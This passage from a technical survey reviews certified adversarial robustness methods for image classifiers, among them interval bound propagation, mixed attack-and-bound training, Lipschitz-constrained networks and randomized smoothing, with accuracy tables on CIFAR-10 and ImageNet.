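with the sum running over all the rivals. Lowering any margin raises this loss. If a verifier's lower bounds replace the true margins, the result is therefore at least as large as the worst loss in the ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this upper bound to Wong and Kolter (2018), who computed the margins from a linear relaxation of the network. The bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so training software can compute their gradients and reduce the loss in the usual way.

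Suppose there is one rival label. The margin is 3 on the original picture and 1 on the best attack found, and the verifier can guarantee only that it never falls below −1. The corresponding losses are about 0.05, 0.31 and 1.31, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31. Adversarial training reduces the attack loss of 0.31. Certified training, the general name for methods that use bounds in the loss, reduces the bound-based loss of 1.31. It can make the network more robust or the bound tighter, and both help the verifier later. If the bound-based loss falls below log 2, about 0.69, every margin in the ball is positive and the picture is certified.

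### Training with intervals

Gowal and colleagues (2019) computed the bounds with interval arithmetic, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP), but the intervals are extremely wide in an untrained network. If every input to a layer can vary by d in either direction, a neuron's total can vary by d times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With 100 inputs and weights of about 0.1, each layer makes the interval ten times wider, before the ReLUs cut off part of it. The signal stays about the same size, because positive and negative weights largely cancel. After a few layers, the bounds and any loss computed from them contain almost no information.

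As Kaulen and colleagues describe, Gowal's group dealt with this in two ways. They started training with a radius of zero and raised it to its final value over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. They also mixed the ordinary loss with the one computed from bounds:

κ · (loss on the original picture) + (1 − κ) · (loss from interval bounds).

The weight κ on the ordinary loss fell from 1 to 0 while the radius grew, so the network learned to classify before it had to be certifiably robust. In 2021, Shi and colleagues chose initial network weights that slow the growth of the intervals, which allowed a shorter schedule. De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at radius 2/255 take 160 epochs: one of ordinary training, 80 in which the radius grows, and 79 at the full radius.

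Training can reduce the interval loss only by narrowing the intervals, which limits what the network can compute. Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, and the next computes a − b. The result is 2x2, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic puts it between −4 and 4 because it bounds a and b separately, so x1 does not cancel. In a network without ReLUs, interval bounds are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. IBP training therefore favours smaller weights and paths that agree in sign. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence from Mao and colleagues that IBP-trained networks have interval bounds closer to the exact ones, and that networks trained with other relaxations do not.

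A network that can't easily use cancellation classifies less accurately. In a careful recent evaluation at radius 2/255, a network trained only with IBP reached 67.5% clean accuracy, about 20 points below De Palma's network trained on attacks. Both training methods aim for robustness to the same input changes, so most of that difference comes from making the network's robustness provable.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

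Networks trained with linear relaxations such as CROWN often have lower certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP, even though linear relaxations are tighter than intervals. Jovanović and colleagues (2022) found that tightness matters, but the loss also has to be easy to minimize by following its gradient.

Discontinuity is one obstacle, which Melis and colleagues also mention. For a ReLU whose input lies between −2 and u, the original rule in CROWN and DeepPoly gives the lower line a slope of 0 if u is below 2 and 1 if u is above 2. The lower bound on the ReLU's output is therefore 0 at u = 1.99 but −2 at u = 2.01. A tiny change in one weight can thus make the loss jump, and the gradient does not reflect this. The interval lower bound is 0 at both values of u.

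Jovanović and colleagues called the other obstacle sensitivity. In a linear relaxation, the bounding lines in each layer depend on those in all the earlier layers, so the final bound is a complicated function of the weights. Its gradient is accurate only for tiny steps, so a normal training step can make the bound worse. Interval bounds depend on the weights in a simpler way.

If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should improve training with the tighter relaxations. De Palma cites work by Balauca and colleagues (2025) that smooths the loss by averaging it over Gaussian noise. The paradox also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a linear relaxation for the output, and gradually returns to pure intervals during training. At radius 2/255, it did slightly better than IBP, and its lead in certified accuracy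 grew to five points when Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods. At 8/255, its published certified accuracy was 33.4%, below the 35.0% that Shi and colleagues reached with IBP a year later.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and a bound overestimates it. Since 2023 the most successful methods have aimed somewhere in between.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), runs an attack to find a point with high loss in the ball, then computes interval bounds over a much smaller box near that point, which keeps the intervals narrow. TAPS, by Mao and colleagues (2023), splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs an attack on the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate. The variant STAPS does the same with SABR's small box.

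MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), is the simplest of these methods. It computes both losses and averages them:

(1 − α) · (loss on the attacked picture) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

In the example with losses of 0.31 and 1.31, an α of 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.81. De Palma's settings show that little of the interval loss is necessary when the radius is small. At 2/255, the best α for MTL-IBP was 0.004, and SABR's box was one hundredth as wide as the full ball. At 8/255, α was 0.5 and SABR's box was 0.7 times as wide as the full ball, so both methods were much closer to plain IBP.

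None of these losses is a true upper bound, so a low value doesn't prove that a network is robust. This does no harm because a separate verifier supplies the proof after training, but that verifier has more work to do. With bound propagation alone, one MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.4% at radius 2/255, slightly below the 52.9% of an IBP network. Branch and bound raised the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy to 63.2%. Certified training and complete verification now depend on each other, and Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of networks from certified training in the 2026 verification competition.

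Verification takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When they lowered the limit to 100 seconds, verification took 208 hours and they found the same best trade-offs.

Two methods from 2026 train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which was trained on attacks. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student so that its last hidden layer resembles the teacher's, even for attacked pictures and across the interval bounds. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give an attacked picture the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. A separate interval loss keeps the student certifiable. The teachers themselves were almost impossible to certify. Melis and colleagues tried ten pictures for each of their teachers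 and certified none within the time limit.

### CTBench and the problem of tuning

Each new method came with its own code, training schedule and settings, so a higher score could mean only more careful tuning. To make comparisons fairer, CTBench (Mao et al., 2025) implements the methods in one library and searches systematically for good settings, with up to 250 trials each. Older methods improved, and much of the apparent progress at the larger radius, 8/255, disappeared. The certified accuracies of IBP, SABR, STAPS or TAPS, and MTL-IBP at that radius were all between 35.2% and 35.5%.

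Kaulen and colleagues argued that researchers can't rank these methods by a single score, because they can nearly always trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. For each method, they ran 300 trials and kept every configuration that no other beat on both measures. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR did best at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, every method, including plain IBP, contributed some of the best configurations. Later researchers had dropped κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, as unnecessary, and restoring it accounted for part of the improvement in the older methods.

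They also tested the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test pictures. When they used separate pictures for tuning, every method did worse at 2/255. Published accuracies, including most of those below, therefore somewhat overestimate accuracy on new pictures.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant by design

Another route avoids the verifier altogether. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a network's scores F(x) satisfy this in the ℓ2 norm, then for any change δ to the picture,

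‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖.

The margin between the correct label and a rival is the difference between two entries of F. To lower it as efficiently as possible, an attacker would reduce one score and raise the other by the same amount t. That lowers the margin by 2t and moves the scores a distance of √2·t. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2 times the distance the scores move, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The label can't change while the margin is positive, so the certified radius is

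radius = margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255, the usual benchmark for these networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general formula, in which √2 becomes 2 for the ℓ∞ norm. The certificate takes a single run of the network, compared with minutes or hours for branch and bound.

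Finding a useful L is harder. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a layer of weights has a constant equal to the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network, the product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero. For example, twenty layers that can each double the length of some vector give a bound of about a million, even if no input doubles in length at every layer.

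Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so that L is at most 1, and train them to produce large margins. Shrinking the weights would also shrink the margins, so the ideal layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Trockman and Kolter (2021) obtained such matrices with the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which is orthogonal whenever A equals minus its own transpose. The layer stays orthogonal as training changes A, but the matrix inversion is slow in large networks.

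*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed the inversion. It starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at each training step by another matrix that is very close to a rotation. Because the steps are small, a few matrix multiplications are enough to compute this second matrix accurately, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. Networks usually combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture with convolutions, but the paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts between its orthogonal matrices. It also replaces ReLUs, which set negative numbers to zero, with a function that takes the absolute value of some entries.

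### Accuracy from 2020 to 2026

The table below gives CIFAR-10 results in the ℓ∞ norm from De Palma, Kaulen and colleagues, and Melis and colleagues. The results are percentages of test images. All the methods use ReLU networks except SortNet, a design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Method | Year | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
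| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 46.3 | 33.4 |
| IBP, improved by Shi and colleagues | 2021 | 66.8 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| SortNet | 2022 | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| SABR | 2023 | 79.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 2024 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned in CTBench | 2025 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

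At the smaller radius, certified accuracy rose by about ten points between 2021 and 2023 and by about two points over the next three years. At the larger radius, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks rose by less than one point in five years, although their clean accuracy rose by about five points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled.

Some of the recent improvements are also smaller than the variation between runs. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at 8/255 and found a mean certified accuracy of 35.05%, with a margin of error of half a percentage point, compared with a mean of 34.89% for the same method without a teacher. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher, they got 59.8% instead of the published 64.6%. They say more tuning might close part of the gap.

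Better verifiers could add little to these scores. AutoAttack left the 8/255 AD-CERT network with 36.7% accuracy, and the verifier certified 35.8%, so at most 0.9 points remain to be proved. At 2/255 the gap is 3.3 points. The networks limit the scores, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally unsuited to 8/255. No ReLU network in the table comes within four points of SortNet's 40.4% at that radius, which supports this suspicion, but at 2/255 SortNet is eight points behind the best network.

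Lipschitz networks improved more steadily in the ℓ2 norm. These CIFAR-10 results at radius 36/255 come from Hu and colleagues. SLL, LiResNet and BRONet are earlier designs that also limit the Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Extra generated data | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 | no | 73.3 | 64.8 |
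| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |

The higher numbers don't mean these networks are more robust than those in the first table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 2/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.43, three times the radius here. But an ℓ2 ball of that radius allows larger changes to a single pixel, so neither certificate implies the other.

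Extra data helped most. Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points and that of the middle-sized LipNeXt by 6. The effect of network size depends on the design and the data. SLL has eleven times as many parameters as the Cayley network, but its certified accuracy is only 3.4 points higher. Without extra data, making LipNeXt four times larger raised its certified accuracy by 2 points. When Hu and colleagues enlarged it further, certified accuracy fell while clean accuracy kept rising, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With the generated images, doubling the size added another 2.5 points.

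Most of the improvement is at small radii. At 108/255, three times the usual radius, a 2022 network called AOL still has the best certified accuracy among networks trained without extra data, 49.0%, though its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The small LipNeXt reaches 45.9% at this radius and the larger one 43.3%, so the added size reduced certified accuracy.

Lipschitz networks had long performed poorly on ImageNet. LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy on it at radius 36/255, compared with 52.3% and 40.7% for a BRONet with 86 million parameters that had extra data. A version of the large LipNeXt trained for radius 1 has 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, up from 14.2% for LiResNet, but its clean accuracy is only 41.0%. Hu and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth on a 400-label subset of ImageNet. Making the layers four times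 wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

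## Randomized smoothing and its limits

The methods described so far depend on a network's internal structure, so researchers usually have to design or train the network to suit the proof. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. A program adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If that label is frequent enough, no small change to the picture can alter the result. The network can have any size or design, which is why smoothing produced the first certificates for ImageNet.

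### From differential privacy to smoothing

Some earlier defenses had averaged a network's answers over random noise, but without a proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, found a proof in differential privacy, a mathematical framework for publishing results from a database without revealing any single record. A randomized computation A is differentially private if, for any two databases d and d' that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

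P(A(d) in S) ≤ eᵃ · P(A(d') in S) + b,

where a and b are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy then means that a small change to the pixels can't change the distribution of outputs much.

To get a certificate, they averaged the network's score for each label over the noise. Suppose the top label has an average score of s1 and its closest rival s2. An attack within the radius can lower the first score to no less than (s1 − b)/eᵃ and raise the second to no more than eᵃ·s2 + b. The label is therefore safe if

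s1 > e²ᵃ·s2 + (1 + eᵃ)·b.

With a = 0.1, b = 0.01 and a rival at 0.4, the top score has to be above 0.51.

Lecuyer and colleagues called their defense PixelDP. It adds noise to the input or in an early layer, and its robustness guarantee carries over to whatever the later layers compute. They could therefore apply it to Inception, a large Google network for ImageNet, when other certified defenses ran only on small networks.

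But the guarantee was loose, since the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the proof showed. Another group used information theory to prove a larger radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the label probabilities alone. Their proof no longer needed differential privacy, so they renamed the technique randomized smoothing.

### The certified radius

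Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the picture:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c),

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

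R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The runner-up's probability, pB, is at most 1 − pA. Setting pB = 1 − pA simplifies the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), because Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on pA, the certified radius is about 1.16.

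The proof finds the worst base classifier consistent with pA. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and in the case of two labels, A and B, f labels a share pA of the cloud A and the rest B. An attacker who changes x by δ, a vector of length r, moves the whole cloud by the same amount. The certificate has to hold wherever the B points lie, so the proof assumes they lie where they make up as much of the moved cloud as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart, shows that this region consists of the points where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

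The near side of that boundary contains a share pA of the original cloud, so the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x. Moving the cloud brings its centre closer to the boundary by r, and the share with label A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

Suppose the base classifier returns the top class with probability pA when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. In the worst case, its decision boundary is flat, and moving the input a distance r straight toward the boundary lowers this probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability stays above one half as long as r is below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius. Because a base classifier with this flat boundary is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA alone. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond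 R.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a second proof, which relates smoothing to Lipschitz networks. For any base classifier, a change δ to the input can move Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ. An attacker can lower this quantity for A and raise it for B, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the initial gap, Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), by 2/σ gives R. The noise in smoothing limits how fast the output can change, as the design of the layers does in a Lipschitz network.

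### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and select the most frequent label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

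The second step uses new copies because a label chosen for being frequent in one sample tends to look more probable in that sample than it really is.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the selected label, the lower bound on pA is just above 0.99, and at σ = 0.5 the certified radius is again about 1.16. If all 100,000 receive it, the bound is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations, so at σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even if the base classifier gives every input the same label. Using a million copies would raise this limit only to about 2.2. A larger radius therefore usually requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

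### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useful only if that classifier can classify noisy pictures correctly. Ordinary networks do this badly because their training data contains almost no noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures with added Gaussian noise. They certified 500 ImageNet test pictures, using 100,000 noisy samples of each, and reported certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3.

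Salman and colleagues improved the base classifier by training it on adversarial examples that target the smoothed classifier instead of the base one. An attack on the smoothed classifier should lower the correct label's average probability over the noise, but an earlier attack had raised the average loss. If the correct label has a probability of 0.5 on each of two noisy copies, the average loss is 0.69. If it has a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other, the average probability is still 0.5, but the average loss is 2.3. The earlier attack could therefore raise the average loss by making the network very wrong on a few copies, without changing the majority label. With the new attack in training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training provides no guarantee by itself, but the certificate remains valid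 however the base classifier is trained.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. The method's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%, because the denoiser did not remove noise well enough.

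Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. During training, a diffusion model sees pictures of the form

√α·x + √(1 − α)·noise

for many values of α and learns to recover x. Dividing by √α gives the picture plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α. For a given σ, Carlini and colleagues therefore chose the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplied the noisy picture by √α and ran the diffusion model once. They passed the result to BEiT, an image classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They didn't retrain either network.

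The method runs the diffusion model only once because repeated steps add new noise and invent details. With heavy noise, running many steps produced sharper pictures that sometimes showed a different object, while a single step produced blurry pictures that were mostly faithful to the original.

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares this result with earlier ones they collected. MACER trains a network to maximize the certified radius, and DRT combines several networks. All numbers are percentages, and clean accuracy is for the version that did best at radius 0.5.

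| Method | Year | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 2018 | 33.0 | 16.0 | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.0 |
| Salman and colleagues | 2019 | 65.0 | 56.0 | 37.0 | 20.0 |
| MACER | 2020 | 68.0 | 57.0 | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 2020 | 60.0 | 33.0 | 6.0 | – |
| DRT | 2021 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 39.8 | 23.4 |
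| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 13.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 500 test pictures, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about four points. The rows also combine versions with different amounts of noise, so no single classifier reaches all the accuracies in its row. For the diffusion method, the separate results are:

| Noise σ | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 | Certified, 3.0 |
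|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certified radius. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at the lowest noise level and 1.6 at the middle one.

The diffusion method is weak at radius 3, where its certified accuracy is ten points below DRT's. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original input. The small sample size probably contributed too. To certify radius 3 at σ = 1 with 10,000 copies, at most three (0.03%) can receive a different label. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 0.1% can receive a different label.

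Extra training data may explain part of the improvement at small radii, since BEiT was trained on more pictures than the earlier ImageNet networks. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training both the diffusion model and the classifier only on that dataset. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, and it rose to 63.8% when they trained the classifier further on denoised pictures. The best earlier method without extra data reached 60.4%. Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier labelled 72% of the denoised pictures correctly, compared with 60% when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level.

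Deterministic methods have much lower certified accuracy on ImageNet than randomized smoothing. LipNeXt, a 2026 Lipschitz network, reached 22.4% at radius 1, while smoothing with a diffusion model had reached 54.3% four years earlier.

### The ℓ∞ norm and high dimensions

Smoothing does much worse in the ℓ∞ norm, which most work on certified training uses. If an attacker may change each of d pixel values by up to ε, the change can have an ℓ2 norm as large as ε·√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A standard ImageNet image has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0013, or a third of one intensity level. Since 8-bit images change in whole levels, the original is the only 8-bit image within that ℓ∞ radius.

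For smaller images, a given ℓ∞ radius converts to a smaller ℓ2 radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 0.435. With extra training data, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at 2/255. The best ReLU network from 2026 reached 65.1% at that radius without extra data, and its guarantee is deterministic. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is about 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified only 25% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while the best ReLU networks reach almost 36% at 8/255.

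Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. In early 2020, three groups showed that no kind of noise can avoid the factor of √d for the ℓ∞ norm if the certificate uses only label probabilities.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the easiest proof to follow. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every possible base classifier, including one that compares the sum of all d pixel values with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ·√d, because positive and negative noise mostly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by ε·d, which is ε·√d/σ standard deviations, so σ has to grow in proportion to √d to keep the same ε safe.

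Kumar and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on the ℓ∞ radius for independent, symmetric noise of any shape:

radius ≤ σ/(2√2·√d) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

For an ImageNet picture with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require a σ of about 5.2 with Gaussian noise and at least 1.7 with any other noise. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so even a σ of 1.7 would leave little of the picture visible, and replacing the Gaussian noise would not solve this problem.

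*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also covers noise that is not independent from pixel to pixel. If a certificate holds for every base classifier, then shifting the noise by any allowed attack must leave its distribution nearly the same. Otherwise some classifier could distinguish the two distributions and change its label. The noise must therefore be wide in the direction of every attack. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value changes by ε, are at a distance of ε·√d from the centre, and at least d/2 of the directions to these corners are perpendicular to one another. Adding up the noise variance in these perpendicular directions shows that the variance of almost every pixel must grow in proportion to d.

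According to one analysis, certifying in the ℓ2 norm and dividing by √d, where d is the input dimension, is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞ robustness. The supporting theorem describes how the noise must grow with d, but its constants are too loose to show whether smoothing can work in a practical case. For ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5 between the two label probabilities, the theorem requires a typical standard deviation of at least 0.6, while Gaussian smoothing would need about 18.

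Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved the most general result, which holds even if the noise distribution varies from picture to picture. They required only that, for any two pictures at least a fixed distance apart, some base classifier gives them clearly different label probabilities under the noise. Under that condition, the certified ℓ∞ radius can be at most a constant times 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with d. Changing the noise can still help within these limits. At an ℓ1 radius of 1 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise, the earlier choice. None of the distributions they tried did better than Gaussian noise in the ℓ2 norm.

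*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) remarked that such results make smoothing look like "a doomed method" for high-dimensional problems. But a larger picture can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. In a picture four times as wide and four times as high, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four and leaves the object recognizable. When Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and increased σ in proportion, certified accuracy at a given ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. They took this as support for their formula, but it also shows that extra pixels do no harm when they add no detail. Smoothing is difficult on ImageNet because recognizing a thousand kinds of object depends partly on fine detail, which heavy noise destroys.

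Yang and colleagues suggested two ways around the limits. A certificate could use more information about the base classifier than its label probabilities, though one such method was 100 times slower. It could also consider more than the top two labels, which are the only ones existing certificates consider. Blum and colleagues proposed reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise.

### Sampling cost and abstention

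Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples on one graphics card. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 pictures would take about two months, so researchers usually report results on 500 or 1,000. Diffusion models add to the computing time. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy pictures per second on a faster card, so 100,000 copies of one picture took about two minutes.

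Reducing the number of sampled copies from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers the largest possible certified radius only moderately, from about 3.8σ to 3.2σ. A user who only wants a label needs fewer still. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures in 0.15 seconds each, with 65% accuracy. But without the larger sample, the user doesn't know whether a particular label has a certificate. Measuring a system's certified accuracy requires this larger sampling only once, on a test set, but a system that acts only on certified answers needs it for every input.

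Hu and colleagues object that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would require many more samples. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the application. With 100,000 inputs, the procedure could issue up to 100 false certificates on average. The objection about samples is weaker, because the number required grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. When all copies receive the same label, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. With 100,000 copies, the same cut lowers the largest radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the error rate. Rounding errors, which the theorem ignores, can also cause false certificates.

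A smoothed classifier also abstains when no label is clearly ahead. In the ImageNet test with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common than it was on these ordinary pictures, because the certificate guarantees only that the correct label stays the most probable one, and its lead can be tiny near the edge of the certified ball.

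In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16, a change of length 1.1 can lower the label's probability to 55%. With 100 copies, the classifier would then abstain about 99% of the time, because it needs at least 67 matching labels to reach the required confidence. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label's probability stays well above 50%. Requiring at least 75% reduces the radius in this example to 0.83, and the classifier would then answer about 97% of the time.

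### Work on images after 2023

Researchers continued to work on each of these limits. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) extended denoised smoothing to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method used a text-to-image model as the denoiser and adapted it with a few synthetic images, so it needed no training data from the task. The paper reported better certified robustness than earlier methods that used the full training set. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) used the diffusion model itself as the classifier.

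*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) follows the suggestion to reduce dimensions by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces, and derives from this an ℓ2 certificate for the original image. This addresses the size of the ℓ2 radius, but converting the radius to the ℓ∞ norm still divides it by √d.

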